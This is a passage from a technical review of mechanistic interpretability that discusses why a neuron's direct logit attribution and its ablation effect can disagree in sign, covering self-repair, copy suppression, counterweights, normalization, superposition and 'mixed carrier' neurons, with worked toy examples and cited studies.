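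Their analysis of the weights found that, for 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts it among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowers most. When they removed everything from the head except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions for ordinary web text.

A copy-suppressing head produces self-repair without changing what it computes, because it has less to suppress when an earlier component stops predicting a word such as "love". McDougall and colleagues measured this in the name-completion task, where three heads copy the right name to the output. When they ablated these heads, later heads raised the right name's lead, and two copy-suppressing heads accounted for 39% of that rise.

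Much of the remaining repair came from backup heads. When the three copying heads are active, copy-suppressing heads attend more to the name and lower its logit, while backup heads attend less to it and so raise its logit less. Ablating the copying heads therefore both weakens the suppression and increases the backup heads' contribution to the name's logit.

McDougall and colleagues also tested which part of the copying heads' output the backup heads respond to. They removed the part along the name's unembedding column, which determines the name's logit in DLA. The responses of most backup heads changed only a little, so these heads respond mainly to directions that DLA ignores.

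Copy suppression can oppose a neuron that carries only one feature, as long as the target token already appears in the prompt. The prompt "The parents" does not contain "are", so another mechanism would have to explain a sign mismatch there.

### Counterweights and graded ablation

An ordinary ablation compares two values of a neuron's activation, the original and the replacement. With only two values, we can't tell whether a later component switches on when the neuron's normal output is missing or always responds in proportion to the neuron's activation. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the activation in steps.

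They used pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the fact they assert, and asked four models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families for a verdict. The output measure was the lead of the correct verdict over the wrong one. In each model, one or two "core" neurons, such as the Llama neuron described earlier, carry more than half of the total preference for the correct verdict. Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner statement, with midpoint $m$. The researchers set the activation to

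$$a(\lambda) = m + \frac{\lambda}{2}(a - a').$$

When the dose $\lambda$ is 1, the activation is unchanged. At $\lambda = 0$ it is the midpoint, which is the same for the true statement and the false one, and at $\lambda = -1$ it is the partner's activation.

Every ordinary ablation also corresponds to some dose, though the researcher usually doesn't know which. If the activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, zero ablation is a dose of −2 on the true statement and +2 on the false one. It reverses and doubles the neuron's signal on the true statement but only doubles it on the false one, so an average over both would be hard to interpret. Mean ablation is close to zero dose on average, but the dose can be large for pairs whose two activations are nearly equal.

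At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution $E$ of each later unit. This is the fall in the correct verdict's lead when they replace the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core neuron has received the same dose. Between $\lambda = -1$ and $\lambda = 1$, they found that

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

The constant term, "own", is what the unit contributes when the core carries no information about the verdict. The slope $\gamma$ is negative for a counterweight and positive for a "relay", which passes on the core's signal.

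Of 81 later units that the core could influence, 68 fitted this law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. The units include neurons and directions in the attention and MLP weight matrices. A unit counted as fitting if its slope was reliably different from zero, which shows that it responds to the core but not that the response is linear. The evidence for linearity comes from doses of ±0.5, where lines fitted at −1, 0 and 1 predicted the contributions with a median error of 9% of each unit's range and explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit equally well. They do not claim that the law holds beyond $\lambda = -1$, where the response levels off.

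Units whose input weights align more closely with the core's write vector tended to have slopes of larger magnitude, but the alignment doesn't determine a slope's sign or exact value. The rank correlations between alignment and slope magnitude were between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models.

One neuron in the last block of Qwen2.5-7B is a strong counterweight. Its contribution, summed over true and false statements, was −5.74 in the unmodified model and −1.01 when both core neurons took their partner values. A straight line through those values gives $\text{own} \approx -3.4$ and $\gamma \approx -2.4$, so more than half of the neuron's opposition would remain with the core at its midpoint and must come from elsewhere in the model.

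If everything is linear, $\gamma$ is also the part of the core's ablation effect that passes through this neuron. Swapping the two core neurons lowered the correct verdict's lead by 10.3. Without the counterweight's response, the lead would have fallen by about 12.7. The counterweight therefore shrinks the effect by a fifth, and it would have to be more than five times as strong to reverse it. The swap lowered the lead in all four models, which was expected because Ahmad and colleagues accepted a neuron as a core only if it supported the correct verdict on both kinds of statement. A neuron whose counterweights outweighed it would have failed that test, so the study cannot show how common reversals are.

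### Opposing neurons with readable labels

Many of these counterweights have write vectors that are easy to read. The Qwen neuron lowers the logit of "false", and others raise "wrong" or lower "true". DLA depends on a neuron's activation as well as its write vector, so a label based on the write vector alone can't establish a sign mismatch, even when the neuron opposes the correct verdict on both true and false statements.

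Suppose the Qwen neuron has an activation of 2 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. On the true statement it lowers "false", so its DLA is positive for the correct verdict. Swapping in the activation of 3 from the false statement lowers "false" further, which increases the correct verdict's lead and gives a negative ablation effect. On the false statement, DLA and the ablation effect are both negative, so the two measures disagree in sign only on the true statement.

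Even that mismatch comes from the reference value, because 2 lies between 0 and 3. It would disappear with zero ablation and a fixed scale. The activations are invented, and Ahmad and colleagues did not compare the signs of DLA and the ablation effect for these neurons.

### How much of the repair is normalization

Rushing and Nanda found that the final normalization also contributes to self-repair, although they had expected later heads and MLP blocks to explain nearly all of it. It contributes through the rescaling described in the previous section. If the original scale is 1.02 times the new one, a logit of 15 rises by 0.3, which more than offsets the loss of a direct effect of 0.2.

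Among the 2% of tokens where one Pythia-160M head had its highest DLA, ablating the head reduced the normalization scale on 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, in the last attention layer, only normalization could still respond to the ablation. Zero-ablating that head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's DLA was positive, which shows that rescaling alone can reverse the sign in a real model.

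Rushing and Nanda put normalization's share at around 30%. They calculated this by dividing the repair due to normalization by the head's DLA and limiting each result to between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere they describe the figure as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. They advise treating the figure as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise value.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that normalization matters little in their setting. In a check on 50 pairs per model, it explained at most 4.5% of the change in the later units' contributions. Their result and Rushing and Nanda's can both be right, because the experiments differ. Replacing one or two neurons' values with those from a nearly identical statement should hardly affect the length of the residual stream, while replacing a whole head where it is most active can shorten it noticeably. Rushing and Nanda also measured a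 single logit, while Ahmad and colleagues measured a logit difference, which is usually much smaller. The same ratio of 1.02 adds only 0.06 to a logit difference of 3. Normalization's share seems to depend on the intervention and the output measure, so neither study's figure can serve as a fixed correction to an ablation effect.

### One mechanism or several

The larger disagreement is whether self-repair has a single explanation. Rushing and Nanda think this is unlikely, because the response varies so much from token to token and involves normalization, different neurons on different prompts, and probably other mechanisms. Ahmad and colleagues reply that a single coupling, already present before the ablation, explains it, and that some of the apparent noise arises because ordinary ablations perturb each prompt by a different amount.

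The argument about doses is convincing within its limits. A fixed slope would still produce scattered responses if one prompt received a dose of −2 and another a dose of +2. Ahmad and colleagues also tested the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach fitted the law, all as counterweights.

The law can also describe a backup component that seems inactive. If $\text{own} = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -0.5$, a component contributes nothing at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.5 at $\lambda = 0$. In an ordinary ablation it would appear to switch on, although its slope was already −0.5 before the ablation. Under their definition, this component is also a counterweight. Much of the dispute is therefore about what counts as a mechanism. The slope summarises how a component responds, but copy-suppressing heads and backup heads reach similar slopes through opposite changes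 in attention.

The evidence for a single mechanism is also narrower than the claim. Ahmad and colleagues studied one true-or-false task at one token position, and chose units with readable write vectors. They say this choice determines the ratio of counterweights to relays. Thirteen of the 81 units and three of the ten heads did not fit. Their lines describe averages over hundreds of statement pairs, whereas Rushing and Nanda found the noise on individual tokens. An average slope can hide large differences between prompts. In the two-neuron example, neuron B does not respond to neuron A on the prompt with $b = -1.5$, but responds strongly when $b = -0.2$.

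For now, it seems safest to assume that standing opposition is common but probably doesn't explain every case. It is also the most plausible way for a neuron with one feature to show a repeatable sign mismatch, because its strength isn't limited to 100% of the neuron's DLA.

### Finding the components that respond

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) look for components that compensate for an ablation by ablating each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the component of interest. They score each candidate by subtracting the size of its effect in the intact model from the size of its effect after the removal. A backup component has little effect in the intact model and much more after the removal, so it gets a high score.

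Gong and colleagues tested this on the name-completion task, using the same three copying heads and eight backup heads identified in earlier work. Ablating the three copying heads lowered the correct name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, partly because the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The new score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model and 50% for chance. When they instead ablated other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method was finding backups for these three heads in particular.

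They also repeated the test with normalization frozen. The backups kept about 80% of their increase in effect, so rescaling by normalization did not create them. The ranking improved to 98%, so the backups were easier to find without the rescaling.

A high score does not prove that a head carries the repair, so Gong and colleagues tested this by ablating the three copying heads again while holding the eight top-scoring heads at their outputs from the intact model. This reduced the right name's lead by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, although the random result varied widely. The evidence is weaker outside this task. In 11 of 12 other tests, heads with higher scores tended to carry more of the repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

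The score is highest for components whose effects grow after an ablation, so it can give a low rank to a component that causes a sign mismatch. In the two-neuron example, ablating B changes the lead by 0.8 when A is active but has no effect once A is ablated. Because B's effect shrinks, B gets a negative score and lands near the bottom of the ranking, although it is the sole cause of A's mismatch. A researcher looking for counterweights should therefore check both ends of the ranking.

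A simpler method is to compare each later component's DLA before and after the ablation. B's DLA rises from −0.8 to 0, which correctly identifies it as the source of the response. When Gong and colleagues tested this comparison on the backup heads, it scored 97%, slightly better than their own score, though earlier researchers had identified those heads in much the same way. The comparison requires a known target and competitor, which anyone investigating a sign mismatch already has. Gong and colleagues tested both methods only on attention heads, so it is still unknown how well either would find single neurons.

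## What it means for a neuron to carry several features

The remaining explanation for the example neuron's +0.2 and −0.1 is that the neuron carries two features with opposite effects on "are". Testing this requires a clear rule for when a neuron carries a feature and when two features are distinct.

### A definition of "mixed carrier"

Recent papers use the word "carrier" in at least three ways. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, calls a neuron a carrier of a Python construct, such as the `for` loop, if it is among the 5% of neurons that respond most to that construct. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, apply the word to features instead of neurons. Their carriers are about 50 directions that sparse autoencoders keep finding in each of two Pythia models through most of training. In *Cross-Layer Interaction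 under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), a carrier is any component that a researcher patches or ablates, such as an attention head or an MLP block. None of these definitions involves the direction in which a neuron pushes the output.

Under Wilam's definition, most sharing follows from the number and size of the sets. With 169 constructs and 5% of the neurons in each set, the average neuron belongs to about eight sets, whatever the model has learned. Some neurons belong to many more because the sets tend to include the same neurons, as Wilam found in the earlier study of this model. But a neuron could belong to twenty sets and help the same token in all of them.

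A definition that helps with sign mismatches has to include the effect on the target. It also has to cover both the neuron's input and its output. Say that a neuron *responds to* a feature if changing that feature, and nothing else about the prompt, changes the neuron's activation. Say that it *writes* a feature if its write vector has a component along the direction that later layers use to read that feature. For a given target and competitor, a neuron is then a mixed carrier if at least one of these holds:

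- It responds to two features, and its average ablation effect is positive on prompts that have only the first and negative on prompts that have only the second.
- Its write vector has components along two features, and removing one component lowers the target's lead while removing the other raises it.

No published study seems to use this definition, and a looser one is possible. But a definition that accepted any difference in effect would count almost every neuron with two features, because two features hardly ever have exactly the same effect.

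A neuron can be a mixed carrier for "are" over "is" without being one for "cat" over "dog", and the label applies to only one stage of training. Wilam zeroed each construct's carriers in the final version of OpenCoder-1.5B and measured the loss on tokens that Python's grammar largely determines. For the median construct, this raised the loss by 0.40 nats more than zeroing a random set of the same size. In the same final version, zeroing the neurons that had been carriers 4% of the way through training raised it by only 0.14 nats more, which is indistinguishable from zero. The neurons behind the behaviour had therefore changed, even though the model's loss on most of these tokens had stayed flat in between.

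### Polysemanticity and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated properties of the input, whatever its effect on the target. A neuron that fires for both plural subjects and French text is polysemantic, but if it supports "are" over "is" in both cases, it is not a mixed carrier for that pair.

A mixed carrier doesn't have to be polysemantic either. In "The key to the cabinets", the subject is "key", so the correct verb is "is". A neuron might respond both to plural subjects and to plural nouns that come between the subject and the verb, like "cabinets". These properties are closely related, but the neuron's ablation effect for "are" could be positive with one and negative with the other.

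The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines features as being in superposition when their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each feature's value to a chosen accuracy.

A simple example stores two features in one number, adding 1 if the first is present and subtracting 1 if the second is. One ReLU recovers the first feature from positive values, and another recovers the second from negative values. This fails only when both features are present and cancel to zero. If each feature occurs independently on 1% of inputs, both occur on 0.01% of inputs, and the ReLU decoder explains about 99% of the variance in each feature. The best linear decoder explains only half of the variance, however rare the features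 are.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions, each aligned with a different neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions remain perpendicular. Shi and colleagues also report polysemantic units in models with more capacity than they need. They list rotation, redundancy from noise in training, and limited capacity as competing explanations, and find that nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis that polysemantic neurons alone cannot confirm.

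The definition of a mixed carrier applies to a neuron regardless of what made it that way, so it doesn't depend on this debate. Superposition matters more for explaining how a neuron comes to write a feature that it doesn't respond to.

### One activation and one write vector

However many features a neuron carries, it has one activation at each token position and one write vector. For a fixed target and competitor, only the activation in the DLA formula, $a(w \cdot u)/s$, can change sign between prompts. If the activation is never negative, DLA has the same sign on every prompt where the neuron fires, and that sign can be computed from the weights without sampling prompts. Such a neuron cannot directly favour "are" when it detects one feature and "is" when it detects another.

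The ablation effect can still change sign from prompt to prompt, as it did in the two-neuron example. But the constraint limits the information the neuron gives later layers. If its activation is 1 on a prompt with feature A and 1 on a prompt with feature B, it adds the same vector both times. Later layers cannot distinguish A from B using this neuron alone, so any difference between the two ablation effects must come from other information in the model, such as other neurons that detect B. If the activation is instead 1 for A and 2 for B, a later neuron with a threshold between those values can respond only to B.

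The argument is exact for ReLU and nearly exact for GELU, but it fails for gated neurons, whose activations can be strongly negative. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) gives two descriptions of each gated neuron, one for its positive activations and one for its negative ones. Like the single number that stores two features, a gated neuron could have positive activations for A and negative ones for B, and its DLA would then change sign between them.

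### Pooling

One way for a mixed carrier to show a sign mismatch is through an average over prompts with different features. Suppose a neuron responds to feature A on 80 prompts and to feature B on 20:

| Prompts | Number | DLA | Indirect effect | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 80 | +0.1 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Feature B | 20 | +0.2 | −1.2 | −1.0 |
| Average | 100 | +0.12 | −0.24 | −0.12 |

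The averages have opposite signs, although the two measurements agree on 80 of the 100 prompts. If a fraction $q$ of the prompts have feature B, the mean ablation effect is $0.1 - 1.1q$, which is negative when $q$ exceeds 1/11. With 9 such prompts in 100 the mean would be +0.001, and with 10 it would be −0.01. The mean DLA is positive for any $q$.

A single later neuron with a threshold can produce these numbers. Suppose the first neuron's activation is 1 for A and 2 for B, and each unit of activation adds 0.1 directly to the lead of "are". The later neuron takes this activation as its input and lowers the lead by 2.4 for each unit above a threshold of 1.5. The later neuron is off when A is present. When B is present, it has an activation of 0.5 and lowers the lead by 1.2, so zeroing the first neuron removes 0.2 from the lead and restores 1.2.

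The same numbers would result if A and B were weak and strong cases of one feature.

If a neuron's activations are never negative, its DLA has the same sign on every prompt. If every ablation effect also has that sign, the two averages must agree. So when the averages disagree, later layers must reverse the neuron's direct contribution on at least some prompts. Here they do so on the 20 prompts with feature B, and that reversal carries over to the average for the whole dataset.

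For a gated neuron, the mean DLA and the mean ablation effect can differ in sign even when the two measures agree in sign on every prompt. Suppose half of the prompts have feature A, with a DLA of +0.3 and an ablation effect of +0.1, and the other half have feature B, with −0.2 for both. The mean DLA is then +0.05 and the mean ablation effect is −0.05. The later layers weaken the neuron's effect on the prompts with feature A, but they don't reverse it on any prompt.

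### Interference

A neuron can also respond to one feature but write two. Suppose the example neuron fires for plural nouns. After "The Birds", the right verb is usually "are", but it is "is" if the words are the title of the film. Suppose a later neuron detects titles and lowers the lead of "are" over "is" by 1 for each unit of its activation. Suppose also that the plural neuron writes partly along the direction the title detector reads.

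On a prompt where the title detector is already active, the plural neuron adds 0.2 directly to the lead of "are" and 0.3 to the detector's input. Zeroing the plural neuron removes both, so the lead rises by 0.1. Like the example neuron, it has a DLA of +0.2 and an ablation effect of −0.1. Removing only the title component of its write vector would raise the lead by 0.3, and removing the rest would lower it by 0.2, so the neuron meets the second condition for a mixed carrier. If the title detector is far below its threshold, it stays off whether or not the plural neuron is zeroed, and the ablation effect is +0.2.

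Shi and colleagues give the general formula for this kind of interference. If $h$ is a layer's activation vector, $f_j$ is the value of feature $j$ and $d_j$ is its direction, a component that reads feature B along a direction $v$ receives

$$v \cdot h = (v \cdot d_B)\,f_B + \sum_{j \neq B} (v \cdot d_j)\,f_j + \text{residual}.$$

The first term on the right is the signal. The sum is cross-talk from every other feature whose direction isn't perpendicular to $v$, and it includes what the plural neuron adds to the title detector's input.

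When there are more features than dimensions, some feature directions must overlap. For $d$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, the squared overlaps between ordered pairs of different directions add up to at least $d(d-m)/m$. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions and ten times as many features, the root-mean-square overlap is at least about 0.015, roughly the same as for random directions.

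This cross-talk is small, and a threshold in the later component can remove it altogether. Interference should therefore reverse a sign mainly when the overlap is unusually large, or when something else in the prompt has already switched on a later component that strongly affects the target. But when a neuron's DLA is tiny, even a little cross-talk can outweigh it. No one seems to have measured how often interference reverses a sign in a language model.

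### Hard cases for the definition

In the film example, the plural-noun neuron raises "are" directly and lowers it through the title detector, and whether these effects come from one feature or two depends on what the later neuron responds to. A real title detector also fires for "Titanic", which contains no plural noun, so the direction it reads represents a second feature that varies independently of the first. If the later neuron responded only to plural nouns, both effects would belong to the same feature, and the plural-noun neuron would not be carrying several. A researcher can check this by testing the later neuron on prompts without plural nouns.

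A neuron that fires for "bank" in sentences about lenders and in sentences about rivers may carry both meanings or only the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) compared MLP activations for pairs of sentences that shared a word but not its meaning, and for pairs that shared a meaning but not a word. Across 407 ambiguous words and nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, a shared word produced more similar activations than a shared meaning. In Llama 2 70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning.

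Ait Hou and Hwa then picked out the neurons in GPT-2 that most reliably detect particular words. For 67.3% of these neurons, the average activations for a word's two senses differed by less than half a standard deviation. They call such neurons sense-blind. Only 0.1% were sense-selective, meaning the averages differed by more than two standard deviations.

Under the definition above, a neuron that responds equally to both senses of "bank" carries one feature, the word itself. It is not a mixed carrier even if its ablation effect is positive in sentences about lenders and negative in sentences about rivers, because its activation doesn't change with the sense. The difference in effect comes from other parts of the model that distinguish the two senses. A neuron whose activation clearly differs between the senses could be a mixed carrier.

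To test whether the difference between these neurons matters, Ait Hou and Hwa replaced their activations with mean values. For neurons selective for the second sense of each word, this raised perplexity by 2.62 on second-sense sentences and by 0.10 on first-sense sentences. For neurons selective for the first sense, perplexity rose by 0.55 on first-sense sentences and fell by 0.10 on second-sense sentences. The result for first-sense neurons is less convincing because ablating random neurons lowered perplexity by 0.64 on the same first-sense sentences.

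The third hard case is a feature that splits into finer ones. "Plural noun" covers plural people and plural objects, and a sparse autoencoder may use one direction for all of them or several narrower ones. If a neuron's ablation effect for "are" is positive for people and negative for objects, the neuron counts as a mixed carrier under the finer features but not under the broad one. Either set of features is acceptable, but a researcher has to choose one before looking at the effects. Otherwise, they could call any neuron whose ablation effect changes sign across prompts a mixed carrier by naming one feature for the prompts with positive effects and another for those with negative effects.

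The sign of an entropy neuron's ablation effect can depend on whether the model is right. The neuron does the same thing in both cases, so the change in sign doesn't show that it carries separate features for "right" and "wrong". It would meet the first condition only if its activation responded separately to two properties of the prompt.

### Evidence that neurons mix features

The most common evidence that a neuron is polysemantic is a list of the texts that activate it most strongly. This evidence is weak, because in a study that Shi and colleagues cite, such texts showed coherent patterns about as often for random directions as for trained neurons.

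Avrahamy and colleagues avoided this problem by looking for features in the weights. Multiplying a neuron's weight vector by the unembedding gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. For neurons that earlier work had linked to a single concept, a few tokens tend to have extreme values and the rest are close to average. This pattern produces high kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. The median single-concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and higher than 95% in OLMo-7B.

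Avrahamy and colleagues' method, ROTATE, searches for a vector that has higher kurtosis than the neuron's weight vector but still points in a similar direction. It then masks the tokens responsible for the high kurtosis and searches again, 50 times for each weight vector. They call the resulting vectors vocabulary channels. They applied the method to 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

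On the input side, they worked with the weights that control whether a gated neuron fires. They assigned each of the neuron's top 1,000 activating texts to the channel that best matched the residual stream at that point, then removed one channel at a time. The activation fell almost to zero on texts assigned to the removed channel and hardly changed on the others. Part of this contrast follows from how the texts were assigned, but the method doesn't guarantee a fall almost to zero. When a language model had to pick the description that best explained why a neuron fired on a text, it chose the assigned channel 49% to 60% of the time, compared with 20% for chance. So random neurons seem to respond to several separable things, though the channels leave a good part of their activity unexplained.

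The output side works differently, because a neuron that fires adds its whole write vector, which contains all of its output channels. Avrahamy and colleagues inserted write vectors into a prompt that gets the model to describe them. Removing a channel made that channel's tokens 87% to 90% less frequent in the answers. When they removed a different channel from the same neuron instead, the first channel's tokens became 14% to 24% more frequent on average, though the effect varied widely between neurons.

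These results fit the conditions for both pooling and interference, since a neuron can respond to several features and can write several groups of tokens when any one of those features activates it. They do not show that the neurons are mixed carriers, because the experiments measured activations and decoded words, not each channel's effect on one token's lead over another. Two channels of the same neuron might push a given target in the same direction.

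*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that different features produce different amounts of activation. The paper studies coordinates of the hidden state in GPT-2, Llama-3.2-3B and two other models, so its "neurons" are not the hidden MLP units discussed here. In GPT-2, the 30% of coordinates most active for positive film reviews and the 30% most active for negative ones overlapped by more than 60%, compared with the 30% expected for two random sets. Some of the excess probably comes from coordinates that are large on any text.

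For the most active coordinates, activations for each topic or sentiment followed a roughly bell-shaped curve, and the curves for different categories overlapped only slightly. They overlapped much more for less active coordinates and in early layers. Haider and colleagues then compared two ways of removing a category: masking whole coordinates, or intervening only when an activation fell within that category's usual range. The second method did less damage to the other categories, by up to 25 percentage points. If MLP neurons behave the same way, a later neuron could separate features with a threshold, as in the pooling example.

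In toy networks, training can produce neurons that carry several features, depending on the loss. Shi and colleagues describe a network with 50 hidden neurons that had to compute a separate ReLU for each of 100 features. When trained on squared error, it computed half of them and ignored the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, it computed all 100, but less accurately. It used 5 to 7 neurons for each feature, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. Language models are trained on a different loss, so these results don't show how much their features share neurons.

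### Evidence that neurons are a good basis

If neurons mixed features heavily, a model's behaviour on one task should depend on many neurons, and a method that separates the features should find a much smaller set of features that does the same job. Arora and colleagues tested this on verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B by comparing MLP neurons with features from sparse autoencoders. When they scored importance with integrated gradients, a common method, the neurons were somewhat less sparse than the features. When they used RelP, the better scoring method mentioned in the first section, the circuit of about 200 neurons was as compact as one made of learned features.

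A similar pattern appeared in a task with an intermediate step, where the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons represented steps such as going from the city to its state, and changing those neurons' activations changed the answer.

These results count against the view that single neurons are too tangled to interpret, but they don't rule out neurons that carry several features. A circuit's size only measures how many neurons matter for one task. A neuron among the 200 for verb agreement might also help with French text or film titles. Sparse autoencoders are also an imperfect standard for comparison because, as Arora and colleagues point out, they can split one feature into several or absorb one into another.

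Some neurons also appear to mix features because words are ambiguous. In the word-sense study, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron shared a word instead of showing two unrelated concepts, though all the inputs contained ambiguous words. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected for this in GPT-2, only about 10% of the neurons lost the polysemantic label. They consider this a lower bound because the correction covered only the 50 strongest detectors for each word.

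For pooling to cause a sign mismatch, the prompts must also contain more than one of the features the neuron responds to. If a neuron responds to plural subjects and to French text, pooling those two features cannot explain a mismatch on English verb-agreement prompts, because the prompts contain no French. Pooling is a more plausible explanation for a mismatch on ordinary web text, which contains many more of the neuron's features.

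## Whether a sign mismatch identifies a mixed carrier

To get from the example neuron's +0.2 and −0.1 to the claim that it carries several features, a researcher needs three premises:

1. The mismatch is real and not noise.
2. The mismatch remains when DLA and ablation use the same settings.
3. Later components' response to a single feature does not explain the mismatch.

If all three premises are true, the only remaining explanation is that the neuron carries several features. The third premise is the weakest. With matched settings, a mismatch shows that later layers respond to the neuron's output, and that their effect is opposite in sign to DLA and larger. DLA and ablation could give the same pair of values whether those layers respond to one feature or two, so the mismatch doesn't support the third premise.

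### Whether the mismatch is real

Retesting on new prompts and templates can settle this for a neuron with an effect as large as 0.1, but most neurons have far smaller effects. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) ablated MLP neurons in a model that has 250,880 of them and measured the change in loss on the model's written reasoning. The median effect of a single neuron was 0.000024. The measurement floor, set by a sham change about as large as a rounding error, was 0.0001, about four times the median effect. Neuron rankings from two separate halves of the data correlated at only 0.059.

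They also ablated 50 groups of 100 neurons. The group's effect was positive in 90% of cases, but the sum of its members' individual effects was negative in all 50. This is the closest published figure to a rate of sign disagreement for neurons, though it compares ablations with other ablations and doesn't involve DLA. The disagreement may come from a tiny bias in the same direction in each run, which would enter the sum 100 times and the group's effect once. The group effects were typically a tenth of the size of the sums, as one would expect from such a bias.

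A neuron's effect on one prediction is easier to detect in a logit difference at one position than in the loss over a long text, so these figures don't rule out reliable signs for the few neurons that matter to a given prompt. But in a survey of every neuron in a model, most of the signs would come from effects too small to measure.

### Whether the settings match

A convincing ablation result can disappear when the reference value changes. The blog post *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* describes an attention head in Gemma-2-2B that seemed to drive one feature of a sparse autoencoder. Zeroing the head's output cut the feature's activation by 57%, but replacing the output with its mean raised the activation by 7%. The author had partly drafted a write-up of the zero-ablation result before trying the mean.

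Zero ablation and resampling can also disagree when no component carries more than one feature. Suppose two components each contribute −0.5 to a total of −1, and the sign of the total decides the answer. Zeroing either component leaves −0.5, so the answer stays the same. Resampling it from a prompt where it contributes +1 gives +0.5, so the answer flips. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that such cases exist for any number of components, two or more.

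For large sets of neurons, the reference value seems to matter less. Li and Subramani repeated their neuron experiments with mean ablation, and the drops in accuracy correlated at 0.80 to 0.98 with those from zero ablation. But a set can keep its overall effect while the effects of some of its neurons change sign. Normalization is probably a rare cause of mismatches outside entropy neurons, since Stolfo and colleagues found no significant difference between total and direct effects in their random neurons.

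### Whether one feature could explain it

A sign mismatch that satisfies the first two premises is not sufficient evidence of a mixed carrier, because a neuron with a single feature can also have one, as neuron A did in the two-neuron example.

Some components always push against "are", so the third premise can't be defended by looking for such components and finding none. *Through the Looking Glass* compared the components that lower a losing token with those that lower its competitor and those that lower tokens chosen at random. Thousands of components push down each token in every context. Removing the eight that most lowered the losing token raised its logit by about as much as removing the eight that most lowered the competitor raised the competitor's. The two increases differed by at most one logit in every model. So a component that lowers "are" is a counterweight to the neuron only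 if it also responds to the neuron's activation.

A neuron can also mix features without producing a sign mismatch. For example, if a neuron supports "are" both for plural subjects and for French text, ablation and DLA can agree in sign on every prompt. The same can happen with a neuron whose features oppose each other, which is a mixed carrier in the strict sense. A gated neuron might have a positive activation for one feature and a negative activation for the other, so that both measurements are positive on prompts with the first feature and negative on prompts with the second.

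*Successor Heads* (2023) describes an attention head that has several functions but no apparent conflict between its direct and total effects. The head continues ordered sequences (such as "Monday" to "Tuesday"), completes acronyms, favours larger numbers and copies earlier text. Under resample ablation, these behaviours accounted for 33%, 11%, 10% and 11% of the head's direct loss-reducing effect, and 30%, 6.5%, 11% and 6.2% of its total loss-reducing effect. Later layers did not much change the behaviours' shares, though such shares can hide reversals on single prompts, and a head is much larger than a neuron.

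### How much a mismatch should change one's mind

A mismatch can be evidence for a mixed carrier without proving it. Let $M$ mean that the neuron is a mixed carrier for the chosen target and competitor, and let $X$ mean that it has a mismatch that survives retesting and matched settings. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(M \mid X)}{P(\text{not } M \mid X)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(X \mid M)}{P(X \mid \text{not } M)}.$$

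The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly a surviving mismatch suggests that a neuron is a mixed carrier. Suppose that 2% of all neurons have a surviving mismatch because of counterweights to a single feature, and that another 8% of mixed carriers have one because of mixing. (All numbers here are invented.) Surviving mismatches then occur in 10% of mixed carriers and 2% of other neurons, so the ratio is 5. If 20% of neurons are mixed carriers, a surviving mismatch raises the odds that a neuron is one from 1:4 to 5:4, and the probability from 20% to 56%.

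If counterweights are more common, the same mismatch means less:

| Neurons with a mismatch from counterweights | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the mismatch, starting at 5% | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 | 21% | 56% | 83% |
| 8% | 2 | 10% | 33% | 67% |
| 20% | 1.4 | 7% | 26% | 58% |

Retesting and matching settings also help, because they reduce mismatches that occur whether or not a neuron is a mixed carrier. If noise and mismatched settings give another 8% of neurons in each group a mismatch, the rates used for the top row rise from 10% to 18% for mixed carriers and from 2% to 10% for other neurons. The likelihood ratio falls from 5 to 1.8, and a mismatch then raises the probability that a neuron is a mixed carrier from 20% to only 31%.

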